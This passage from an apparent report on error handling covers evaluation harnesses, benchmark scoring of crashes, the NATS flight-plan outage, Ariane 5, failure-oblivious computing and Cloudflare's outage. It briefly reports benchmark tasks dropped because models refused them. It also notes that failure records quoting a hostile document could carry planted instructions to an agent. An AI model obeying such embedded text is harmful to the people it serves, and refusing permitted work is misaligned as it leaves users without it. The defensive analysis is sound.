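Testers also have to decide whether an error should end the run. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect stops at the first error by default, but a tester can set it to allow errors on, say, up to 10% of questions, or on any number. It can also retry a question after an error, which can inflate scores. Suppose a bug crashes half of an agent's attempts on one kind of question, and the agent answers correctly whenever it doesn't crash. It succeeds 50% of the time with one attempt, and 94% of the time with up to three retries. UK AISI warns of this effect and advises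 testers to compare results on retried questions with results on the others, which is possible because Inspect keeps the original errors.

Most benchmarks try to separate the agent's failures from those of the equipment. *InfraDev* (2026), which tests agents on code for AI infrastructure, scores an empty or missing answer as zero because dropping it would reward models that give up. It counts faults in the test harness separately. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of agents that take over half-finished programming work, restarts a run after a network failure but counts an exhausted budget as the agent's failure. In *InfraBench* (2026), agents repair servers and networks, so they can damage the machines they run on. The benchmark retries setup failures without scoring them but scores everything after the agent starts, so that an agent can't get a second attempt by breaking its environment.

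Benchmarks differ in how they score timeouts. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, counts a timeout as the agent's failure, while *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of everyday digital tasks, discards the attempt and runs the task again. LatticeFlow's *Python Scorers*, the manual for a commercial evaluation tool, also advises against scoring a timeout as zero, because a timeout doesn't show whether the model was right. Avoiding a zero makes sense when the model's server was slow to respond. When the agent itself was slow, a rerun gives it a second chance that a customer might not. Buchanan and colleagues grade whatever the agent had finished when time ran out, and 11.8% of those timed-out attempts pass, so an automatic zero would have recorded some completed work as failures.

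Memory crashes are even harder to attribute. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model under six settings, from strict limits on memory and processors to no limits. Between those two extremes, the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Raising the limits to three times the specified amount cut errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Discarding those crashes would have made the agent look better than it was. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, since the agent could now use methods that needed more memory. A memory crash can therefore result from a tight limit or a wasteful method, and the error code alone isn't enough to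 tell which.

No rule is right for every crash, but a benchmark can at least publish what it did with each run. *Accelerate Bench* does this for eight agents. It scored 768 runs, and its table accounts for the 414 it left out: 215 in which the connection to the model failed, 108 cancelled for infrastructure reasons, 26 with other faults and 65 that were usable but older than the three it kept. It chose runs by completion time and status, never by score. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of all attempts from their analysis of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, classing them as infrastructure failures, and readers can judge that exclusion only because the paper reports it.

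Dropping whole tasks changes the denominator too. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 notes report that most remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit, and that the maintainers removed two tasks because models refused them. This makes sense in a test of what models can do, but a company that needs those tasks done would rather know about the refusals.

### Using records to find where a system needs work

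A company with descriptions of 500 failures can sort them by cause. If 200 involve folded photographs, and asking for a flat scan solves three quarters of those, coverage rises from 95% to 96.5%. Without the descriptions, the developers would have to guess what to fix next.

Two audits of agent benchmarks show that detailed records can help reveal faults in the tests. In one, Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine Terminal-Bench's task files, user reports and traces (step-by-step records of earlier attempts). Human maintainers then decided on repairs. On one task, the agents' pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the tests. The repairs moved some of the 19 agents by up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order changed little.

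In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. They searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Language models then judged whether the grading was correct, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, with ambiguous instructions, wrong reference answers or database errors. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Someone who saw only the pass and fail marks could have concluded that the agents needed work, although much of the problem was in the test.

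Developers who rely on failure records alone, however, will keep improving the cases that the system already reports as failures, because undetected errors such as the 300 wrong totals never appear in those records. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, a broken setup left the grading program without a correct answer to compare with, and the program passed outputs that it should have rejected. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. To find such errors, people have to examine records of successes too. A clerk could, for instance, check a random 100 of the 9,500 totals each week, of which about three would be wrong on average.

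Automatic analysis also produces many false leads. Buchanan and colleagues' auditing agents flagged 71.4% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged were repaired. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the agents' reports influenced which tasks were repaired.

### Code that handles errors can cause the worst failures

Every record depends on code that runs only when something has gone wrong, so that code is rarely exercised. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied the consequences in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010. Two people examined each failure, and the team reproduced 73. They called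 48 of the 198 catastrophic because all or most users lost data or access.

In 44 of those 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it wrongly. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8%, it shut down the entire system because a rule meant for one fatal error also caught harmless ones. In 2%, the programmer had left only a note to finish the code later. Tests that did no more than run the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind another 23%. Altogether, simple testing could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

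In one HBase failure, the software behaved much like an agent that records a problem and carries on. When a table grows too large, HBase splits a region of it into two new ones. In this case, HBase removed the old region's entry, and then the file system failed before the new regions existed. The error handler only wrote "split failed" in the log. The record was accurate, but no part of the system acted on it, and users lost the data. The developers fixed the problem by retrying the split.

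A false record can do just as much damage. In an HDFS failure, one computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good blocks as permanently lost for everyone. Each report looked like a proper documented outcome, with an input, an attempt and a result.

Yuan and colleagues studied only failures, so their sample excludes the many errors that the software handled properly, and the 92% figure is not the rate at which error handling fails. Among the 150 less severe failures, only 25% involved wrong error handling. The five systems also predate modern AI agents and were built to survive the loss of individual computers. The type of mistake still carries over, since the harness around an agent is ordinary code with the same kind of error handlers.

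The study therefore supports keeping the handler small and testing it deliberately. A team can feed the invoice reader a blank page, a corrupted file and a server that never answers, and check that each produces a correct record. Aspirator, a checker built for the study, can also find some of these mistakes by looking for three simple patterns, such as an empty error handler. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these findings by the time of publication. Using Aspirator and fixing what it found would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures.

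Fully testing the systems themselves would be much harder. Of the 198 failures, 77% required more than one event, and in most of those the order of events mattered. Most of the events were routine on their own. This is a reason to test what happens after an error rather than try every sequence of events that could lead to one.

### Records that nobody reads

Yuan and colleagues counted a handler that only logs an error as one that ignores it. By that standard, a service that files 500 failure records a day in a folder no clerk opens ignores 500 failures a day. The suppliers remain unpaid even though the service's accounted share is 100%.

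Records go unread partly because there are so many of them. In the 2014 sample, 76% of failures produced an explicit error message, and 84% left a record of every event that triggered them, but the median failure also produced 824 log messages, even in a minimal reproduction. Kirgis and colleagues add, from AI testing, that careful reading takes time and money and that hardly anyone faces consequences for skipping it.

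The harm from skipping it can be hard to see from the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found from its test logs that some models marked wrong had meant to abstain. The harness had separate fields for an answer and for a flag that meant "no answer", but the models sometimes put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field, and the scoring program marked it as a wrong answer. The paper also reports a serious bug in the software around another test and excludes the affected results.

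Short records make most of this reading unnecessary, because the payment program can sort 500 of them by cause and pass only the unexplained cases to a clerk. The detailed trace can stay in storage for the few cases that need it.

### Storage, privacy and attackers

At 2 kilobytes each, 10,000 short records a day add up to about 7 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The same number of 3-megabyte photographs would take up about 11 terabytes, and agents can produce far more text than a document reader does. Reading the records costs more than storing them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having the best models read million-token logs several times can be too expensive, but argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than running additional tests.

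Privacy is a stronger reason to store less. A doctor's invoice can reveal a patient's illness, and a failure record that copies the page stores that information in a second place, often one that more people can open. The record can instead hold the document number, the cause and a link to the original, which keeps its own access rules and deletion date. Kirgis and colleagues likewise suggest anonymising logs and restricting access to them. With only a link, however, nobody can repeat the attempt to check what went wrong once the original is gone.

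Detailed messages can also help an attacker. Suppose a fraudster submits a forged invoice and gets back "bank account does not match the one on file for this supplier, ending 4417". The reply confirms that the supplier exists, reveals part of its account number and shows the fraudster what to change. The service should send the full reason to the clerk and only a reference number with a general message to the sender. Honest suppliers get less help this way, so the service should still send messages such as "please send a flat scan".

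Stored records can also be a route for attack. When Inspect retries a failed run, it runs the code named in the log, and UK AISI advises testers to retry only logs they trust. An agent that reads old failure records has a similar weakness if those records quote a hostile document, because the quoted text could contain instructions to the agent.

### A tolerated failure rate that creeps up

One advantage of halting over recording is that people notice it. A service that records its failures and carries on can slowly get worse without anyone worrying. If the company accepts a failure rate of 5%, nobody has to react when the actual rate rises from 2% to 4.9%. If an alarm goes off at 5%, the easiest way to silence it is to raise the limit to 6%.

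Evaluation software shows how a setting can encourage this. If a tester sets Inspect to score crashed attempts and tolerate any number of them, it marks the run as a success however many crash. The individual errors are still recorded, but someone who looks only at the run's status would miss them. Inspect also guards against a related mistake. After a crash, a tester can write off the questions that were still in progress, and can also limit how many. If more than that were unfinished, as might happen when a model provider's service goes down, manual recovery will not write them off.

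Counting each cause separately catches changes that the total hides. If 5% of 10,000 daily invoices usually fail, chance alone moves the daily total by about 22 in either direction, so 515 failures wouldn't stand out from the usual 500. But if the extra 15 all come from a cause that usually accounts for 5 failures a day, its count rises to 20, far above its normal range of about 3 to 7. A company can also fix the limit in advance, name the person who may change it and keep the old values, so that a slow rise is at least visible. These measures only work if the accounted share is close to 100%, because a failure with no record can't trigger an alarm.

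### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, will soon make some of these records compulsory. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A system that only reads invoices would normally fall under neither annex.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. This is weaker than a duty to record the outcome of every input. The article sets a more exact minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, for example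 by their faces. Those systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result and the input data that led to a match. The minimum doesn't mention input that led to no match, although an operator might well want to investigate a missed match.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy and robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which their makers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. It doesn't specify whether a system should stop safely or carry on and keep a record. In the instructions, makers must also state the system's accuracy and the measure they used. The article doesn't specify the denominator, so a maker could apparently declare either 96.8% or 92.0% for the same system, as long as it names the measure. The Commission must encourage the development of common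 measurement methods, which could close this gap.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, and moved the start date for both articles to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

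The Act exempts systems in the listed areas from these rules if they don't materially influence decisions, but according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, this is difficult to argue for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. The logging duties apply to the finished system rather than the language model inside it, so a company that builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model would take on those duties itself.

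## Stopping at the first unhandled input

Halting, also called failing fast, means stopping a process as soon as it detects an unexpected condition. It looked like a poor choice for the invoice service that stopped at document 20 and left about 9,480 readable invoices unread. Careful engineers still choose it, though. How well it works depends largely on how much of the system stops and what happens to the input afterwards.

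### What stopping protects

Suppose a bug makes the invoice reader lose count at a blank page, so that it assigns the total on document 21 to document 20, the total on document 22 to document 21, and so on. Each number is a real invoice total, so none looks wrong, and the payment program sends thousands of suppliers another supplier's amount. If the reader instead compares its count with the number on each file and stops at the first mismatch, the company gets 19 correct totals and no wrong ones.

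Stopping also helps programmers find the bug. A crash at document 20 leads them to the blank page, while a supplier's complaint three weeks later could have dozens of causes. Restarting also clears the program's memory and returns it to a state its programmers have tested, whereas a program that carries on after an unexpected condition is probably in a state nobody has examined.

A restart doesn't help, though, if the program has already saved its bad data to disk, and it helps only briefly if the page that caused the crash is still first in the queue.

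### Crashing a small part on purpose

Engineers at Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone exchanges, which have to keep running for years despite software bugs. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and communicate only by messages, so a faulty process can't overwrite another's data. In *Making Reliable Distributed Systems in the Presence of Software Errors* (2003), Joe Armstrong, one of Erlang's creators, advises programmers to write code for the cases in the specification and let the process crash in all others, a policy known as "let it crash". A separate process called a supervisor receives a message with the reason for the crash and starts a new copy of the crashed process. In a telephone exchange, one caller may lose a connection while the other calls continue.

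A separate process should do the repair because the crashed process's data may be damaged and its programmer had no plan for the case. Leaving the case out also means the programmer doesn't have to guess at a handler, which would be untested and could easily return a 0 for an unforeseen document.

George Candea and Armando Fox took the idea further in *Crash-Only Software* (2003). Their programs can be stopped only by crashing them and started only by running their recovery code. A serious program needs recovery code anyway because the power can fail, and a separate shutdown procedure is another possible source of bugs. Running the recovery code at every start also avoids the problem that Yuan and colleagues found with error handlers that rarely run. The design requires a program to keep all important data in a dedicated store, such as a database, and to set a time limit on every request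 to another component, because that component may have just crashed.

Both designs halt only a small part of the system and notify another part of the crash. The rest of the system therefore receives something close to a documented outcome, namely that the worker stopped and why. Suppose the invoice service runs ten workers, each needing 6 seconds per invoice and 10 seconds to restart, and the 500 unreadable documents each crash a worker once. Reading takes about 100 minutes, and the restarts add a little over 8 minutes. The service still delivers totals for all 9,500 readable invoices, compared with an average of 19 when the first crash stops everything.

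### Input that crashes every worker

That calculation assumed that each bad document crashes only one worker. But many queues delete an item only after a worker confirms that it has finished, so that a crash doesn't lose any work. If the document itself caused the crash, the queue sends it to the next worker, which crashes too. Programmers call such an item a poison message.

Supervisors can make this worse. In Erlang, a supervisor that has to restart its workers too often stops, and the supervisor above it must then handle the failure. If the limit is five restarts in a minute and the bad page causes a crash every 2 seconds, the sixth crash comes after 12 seconds. The supervisor above may restart the group, but the page is still there, so the failure passes from one supervisor to the next until the whole program stops. The limit is sensible, since endless restarts would hide the problem.

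The usual remedy is to count the attempts on each item and, after perhaps three, move the item to a separate queue, often called a dead-letter queue, for a person to examine. The system has to save the count before each attempt starts so that a crash doesn't erase it. Each entry in the dead-letter queue can hold the document number, the number of attempts and the reason for each crash.

Setting items aside can also cause problems. If the supplier database goes down for an hour, every invoice fails three times, and the service moves thousands of valid invoices to the separate queue. Items can also depend on each other. If the service sets aside an invoice but processes the credit note that corrects it, the accounts are wrong until somebody deals with the invoice. A well-designed service therefore holds back later items that refer to the one it set aside, and stops altogether when too many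 fail in a row.

### One flight plan on 28 August 2023

A queue in British air traffic control lacked this remedy. The main accounts of what followed come from NATS, the company that controls flights over the UK, and from the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). An independent panel wrote the review for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the industry's regulator.

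The flight plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied with all the rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, converted it into a format that contains the airline's original route and a longer list with extra waypoints, the named positions along a route. At 08:32 this reached a NATS program called FPRSA-R, which extracts the UK part of each route for the controllers. The program worked through the route as follows:

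1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV, in both the long list and the original route.
2. It took the exit point, SITET, from the long list and looked for it in the original route. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so the original didn't contain it.
3. It tried the next point beyond the exit, ETRAT, which the original route didn't contain either.
4. It tried the point after that, DVL, which here meant Deauville in France. The original route did contain a DVL, so the program accepted it, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

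The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. FPRSA-R raised a critical exception, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and failed in the same way. All this took about 20 seconds.

NATS gave the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, a design document that described how to deal with duplicate names, but the programmers missed that part when they wrote the code. The fault occurred only when six conditions were met at once, which had not happened in the more than 15 million plans FPRSA-R had processed. Before accepting a major new version in 2021, NATS ran more than 400,000 test plans. If such a plan turns up once in 15 million, those tests had less than a 3% chance of including one.

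### Six hours to find one message

FPRSA-R wrote a log entry when it stopped. According to NATS, the entry showed that a problem had occurred and when, but did not describe it precisely or identify the flight plan. The entry met two conditions for a useful record, because it was true and nobody could mistake it for success, but it wasn't specific enough to act on.

The plan was still in the system that passes messages to FPRSA-R. That system deletes a message only after FPRSA-R confirms processing it, and FPRSA-R stopped each time before it could confirm. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the plan arrived again and FPRSA-R stopped again. The CAA panel found that the message system had no function for removing a message after repeated failures.

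Staff had followed the procedure for such a failure and set up a "pause queue" to hold back messages. It held back only new messages, and the bad flight plan was already in a different queue, waiting to be sent. The engineers believed that no data was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault inside the program.

| Time | Event |
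|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both copies of FPRSA-R stop |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try to restart the software |
| 09:06 | They call a specialist, who helps remotely |
| 11:00 | Limits on the number of flights take effect |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives, and full restarts of the machines also fail |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells staff how to isolate the message |
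| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last flight limits end |

NATS's own expert on the program eventually found the error message in more detailed logs but had never seen it before. The manufacturer, which knew how the two systems worked together, could tell from the same logs that one message was arriving repeatedly. It had a workaround 19 minutes after the first call, before anyone understood what was wrong with the plan.

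In the meantime, staff typed in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while FPRSA-R handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of earlier plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at first and to 30 by 13:00. The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights airlines cancelled. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the failure.

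### Why the operator defended the stop

NATS had serious reasons for the design. Controllers use flight plans to identify aircraft, and some of their tools use those plans to predict which aircraft will come too close to each other, so a wrong route is more dangerous than a missing one. NATS (2023) argued that the system could not reject the plan without understanding the possible effects, and could not let it through either.

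The company gave the CAA panel more detailed reasons for stopping. The software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, so skipping one and continuing might have passed on more bad data. The exception also interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue for manual handling. Stopping set off an alarm at once and brought in an engineer. The manufacturer added that the system must not lose messages, because later messages overwrite parts of earlier ones, and an update to a missing plan may be corrupted.

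These are good arguments against passing the plan on or deleting it, but weaker ones against setting it aside. The system could have kept the plan and any later messages about the same flight, and alerted a person. In normal operation, staff already typed in the few plans that the software rejected. They could enter 60 plans an hour across seven terminals, which is about seven minutes per plan at each terminal, and this aircraft was still four hours from UK airspace.

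The uncertainty about other plans is harder to dismiss, but a second failure would have helped resolve it. If plans fail independently about once in 15 million, two failures in a row almost certainly indicate a wider fault. A program could set aside one plan, restart to clear its memory, and stop for good if the next plan also failed. Neither this approach nor stopping and restarting would catch a fault that made later routes wrong without raising an exception, so the program would still need to check its results.

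After what it called lengthy discussions with the company, the CAA panel still held that the design should have protected the system better from such data, for example by quarantining it. NATS itself had written in its preliminary report that identifying and removing the message would clearly have handled the error better.

In June 2024, a NATS engineer who had rebuilt the original 2018 version of the software found that it could handle the same flight plan. It detected that the route made no sense, sent the plan for manual handling and carried on with the rest. Unknown to NATS, the manufacturer had left out the check for this when it rewrote the code in 2021. The finding strengthened the panel's case by showing that setting the plan aside was technically possible.

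The old check recognised only one kind of nonsensical input, so it doesn't settle the whole argument. Continuing after an error that nobody can classify takes more confidence. The CAA nevertheless said it would work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R also keeps running after unspecified processing errors.

### Ariane 5 and a shutdown with no way back

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes a shutdown with much less time to recover. It is the report of the official inquiry, chaired by Lions, into the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996.

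The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its position and movement. One was active and the other was a running spare with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the sequence, both tried to convert a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, according to an extract in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*. The conversion failed because the value was larger than 32,767, the maximum for a signed 16-bit integer.

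The engineers had looked for conversions of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

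The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data link, storing the details in permanent memory and shutting down its processor. Lions wrote that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal". A restarted unit can't easily work out which way a moving rocket is pointing, so neither unit could resume. The rule came from a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off one unit and use the other, but here both units were healthy and both shut down.

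The report on the data link then caused further harm because it could be mistaken for a measurement. According to BTW Media, the two units failed one data cycle apart, or 72 milliseconds, and the active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the forces tore off its boosters. Investigators recovered the copy in permanent memory from the wreckage and used it to establish the cause.

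### Would standard arithmetic have saved the rocket?

According to Intel, Kahan blamed the loss on a programming language that disregarded IEEE 754's default exception handling. In his view, if the language had followed the default, the units would have raised a flag and kept running, and the rocket would have kept its guidance.

The conversion was to an integer, and integers have no NaN, which complicates the claim. Kahan acknowledges in his lecture notes that such a conversion can be invalid even when the processor has no NaN to deliver. The program then receives an ordinary integer. If the true value were 40,000, one processor might deliver the largest 16-bit integer, 32,767, and another the smallest, −32,768. A third might keep only the lowest 16 bits, which gives −25,536. All three look like valid measurements, and only the flag shows that the conversion was invalid.

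The rocket might well have survived even so, because the horizontal bias belonged to a routine that aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the launch pad. On earlier Ariane rockets the routine ran for 50 seconds after flight mode began, so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, and engineers had used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked. A wrong integer would therefore probably have gone into a calculation with no further use. If the same overflow had occurred in a value that steered the rocket, default handling could have sent the rocket off course without raising an exception.

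A raised flag would have helped only if the program read it and responded sensibly. Kahan warns that nobody can ignore an invalid operation unless someone has already arranged to deal with it. But the Ariane specification already required shutting the processor down after any exception, so a program that read the flag and followed the specification would still have stopped.

It is also doubtful that the programming language, Ada, was to blame. Ada let the engineers protect four of the seven variables, and they chose not to protect the others. Lions put more weight on the rule that stopped the processor, and suggested that the units could have kept providing their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. Kahan is probably right that continuing would have been better on this flight, but that is because the program didn't need the number, and the next time it might.

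### When to stop

How much of a system should stop depends on how far the damage could have spread. If two processes share memory, a fault in one may have corrupted the other, so both should stop. Workers that share nothing can fail separately. On 28 August 2023, a single bad flight plan led to a stop that covered every plan in the country. For an invoice service, a crash while reading one page is a reason to stop one worker, but the mismatch in the document count is a reason to stop the batch, because it casts doubt on every later total.

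Stopping also requires a safe state to stop in, which a rocket 37 seconds into its flight sequence doesn't have. A company can stop processing an invoice and pay it the next day. Air traffic control can't halt aircraft in the air, but it can keep new ones on the ground and handle the rest manually, which is why the 2023 failure was expensive but not deadly.

An AI agent can be safe to halt at one step but not at the next. Suppose an agent is changing a customer's flight and has cancelled the old booking when the tool for new bookings crashes. If the harness halts the agent there, the customer has no flight. If the agent books the new flight before cancelling the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves the customer with two bookings, which is usually easier to fix. Programmers can often order the steps this way so that a halt at any point does limited harm.

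The last condition is the harm a delay would do, which grows with the time people need to find the cause and restart. The company can halt a payment run at 10 in the morning without much harm if the invoices are due on Friday, but may not be able to at the deadline. NATS estimated that keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The 2023 failure cost as much as roughly four to nine years of that cover. But the specialist who arrived at 11:47 could not fix the problem by restarting the machines, so arriving earlier would have helped mainly because the manufacturer would have been called sooner. A log entry that identified the flight plan would have cost far less and probably saved more time.

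## Carrying on with a default or guessed value

When a system halts, it loses results that it could still have delivered. Silent substitution avoids this loss by continuing with an unmarked default, guessed or partial value. For document 20, the photograph with the folded total, the service might pass on 0, the net amount of 1,500 euros or last month's total from the same supplier. The payment program then receives a number of the right type, with no sign that it may be wrong. A documented outcome also keeps the batch running, but it reports the total to the payment program as missing.

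A default can be the correct value rather than a substitution. If the company has agreed with a supplier that a blank discount line means no discount, 0% is the correct reading of a blank line. Entering 0% is a substitution when the line contains a discount that the reader can't make out. A rule such as "if there is no value, use 0" treats both cases the same way.

### Servers that ignored their own memory errors

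The best case for carrying on comes from an experiment with ordinary server software. Programs written in the C language store incoming data in reserved blocks of memory called buffers, but C doesn't check whether the data fits. Data that doesn't fit overwrites adjacent memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker insert code. Some compilers add a check that stops the program at the first such error. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, kept the check but let the program continue. Their version discards any data the program tries to write outside a buffer and supplies an invented value when it tries to read outside one.

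The choice of invented values matters because a program may use them to decide when to leave a loop. Midnight Commander, a file manager, sometimes searched past the end of a buffer for the character "/" and would never have stopped without finding one. Computers store characters as small integers, so the compiler runs through all the small integers, supplying 0 and 1 more often because programs load those most.

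The researchers took five widely used programs with known memory errors and compared a version that stopped at the first error with one that carried on:

| Program | Trigger | Version that stopped | Version that carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail reader) | Sender field with many special characters | Exited before the user could read any mail | Shortened the field in the message list, showed it in full in the message |
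| Mutt (mail reader) | Folder name that grew too long when converted | Exited before its interface appeared | Reported that the folder didn't exist, opened other folders normally |
| Apache (web server) | Address-rewriting rule with more than ten captured parts | Lost one worker process, which Apache replaced | Handled the request correctly |
| Sendmail (mail server) | Specially written address, and also every routine check for work | Could not start | Rejected the address, handled later mail |
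| Midnight Commander | Archive with several links to other files | Exited | Showed the links as broken, carried on |

They also used the programs for everyday work while deliberately triggering the errors. The modified Apache ran their project's website for nine months, handling about 400 outside requests a day, and they noticed no problems. When they flooded Apache with bad requests, the version that carried on served other visitors about 5.7 times as fast as the version that kept replacing its worker processes. Restarting Pine didn't help, because the message that stopped it was still in the mailbox, like the flight plan in the NATS queue.

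Rinard and colleagues attribute these results to short error propagation distances: an error in one request rarely affects the next. A server reads a request, handles it, replies and starts again with the next one. Throwing away the excess data also protects the memory that later requests need. In Apache, the lost data didn't affect even the same request, because a rewriting rule can refer to only ten captured parts. In Sendmail and Mutt, the damaged value reached a check that the programmers had already written, for an address that was too long or a folder that didn't exist, so the program could handle an error nobody had foreseen.

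Mutt at least reported an error, but the message could be false. The mail server had looked for a shortened name, so Mutt would report a folder as missing even if it existed under its full name. Midnight Commander likewise showed a link as broken when the original name was correct.

This method depends on later steps tolerating a wrong value. Rinard and colleagues expected it to suit many numerical programs less well, at least until software could track which results depend on invented values, because one error can affect most of a calculation. A day's invoice total is such a calculation. Guessing a payment amount is worse, since a guess of 1,500 euros passes every plausibility check and the money leaves the account.

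Their compiler can log memory errors for administrators, and Sendmail's log showed a steady stream of them. But the researchers acknowledged that hiding errors was one of their main goals, and that people have less incentive to fix an error that does less damage. They recommended the method for programs already in use, whose users need the results and can't fix the faults themselves. They thought it was often better for a program to stop at an error while it was still being developed.

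### Why tolerating faulty messages makes them spread

A program that guesses what a faulty message means can finish its own task but cause trouble for others. Internet engineers have long followed the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". One official version advised silently discarding faulty input when in doubt. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) agree that software must survive bugs and attacks, but they object to tolerating input that the specification doesn't cover.

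Suppose a supplier's software writes "1.800" for 1,800 euros, and the invoice service reads it as 1,800 without reporting a problem. The supplier never finds out and keeps using the format, so every company that later receives these invoices has to treat the dot as a thousands separator too. Then a fuel company writes "1.800" for a price of 1.80 euros per litre, and the same workaround makes the price a thousand times too high. If the first receivers had rejected the format and explained why, the supplier would have had a reason to fix it while that was still easy.

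Thomson and Schinazi describe this as a feedback cycle with two stable outcomes. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its programmers correct it. If most are tolerant, new programs have to tolerate the same faults, which become part of the standard in practice. In one of their examples, some servers using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, wrongly cut the connection if the opening message ended with an empty optional field. So many of these servers were in use that client programmers had to make sure their programs' opening messages never ended that way.

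The proposed remedy is to treat undefined input as a fatal error and send an explicit message to whoever caused it, with enough detail to help them fix it. This works only if someone can update the software, and some devices never get updates. Strict programs also have to be common enough that newcomers encounter them. Attackers can use a server that answers every faulty message from unknown senders to flood a third party with replies, so the server may have to stay silent. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere.

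Treating an error as fatal can also be an excessive response. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange routes, and its specification once required them to reset the whole session after an invalid update. Many operators treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard turned this practice into precise rules. Under those rules, one bad message removes only one route, and the response is predictable.

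Thomson and Schinazi accept more flexibility for input that people write, so their argument doesn't require an AI system to reject a supplier's untidy letter. It applies more strongly to the connection between the reader and the payment program, where the same company can correct both sides. It also applies to web services that silently ignore part of a request, a fault that *SilentProbe* (2026) measured in services that agents use.

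### The same bad file in two versions of Cloudflare's software

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 shows both stopping and substituting. When a file grew too large, the newer traffic software crashed, while the older version gave everyone a bot score of zero. The file listed features, which are the traits of a request that a bot-detection model uses as input. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that didn't filter by database name began to return duplicate columns from a second, underlying database. The duplicates pushed the file past its limit of 200 features, which had seemed generous because the model used only about 60.

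In the newer version, the step that checked the file returned either a result or an error describing the failure, which is the same structure as a documented outcome. The calling code didn't handle the error. It used `unwrap`, a Rust method that extracts the result but crashes if there is an error instead.

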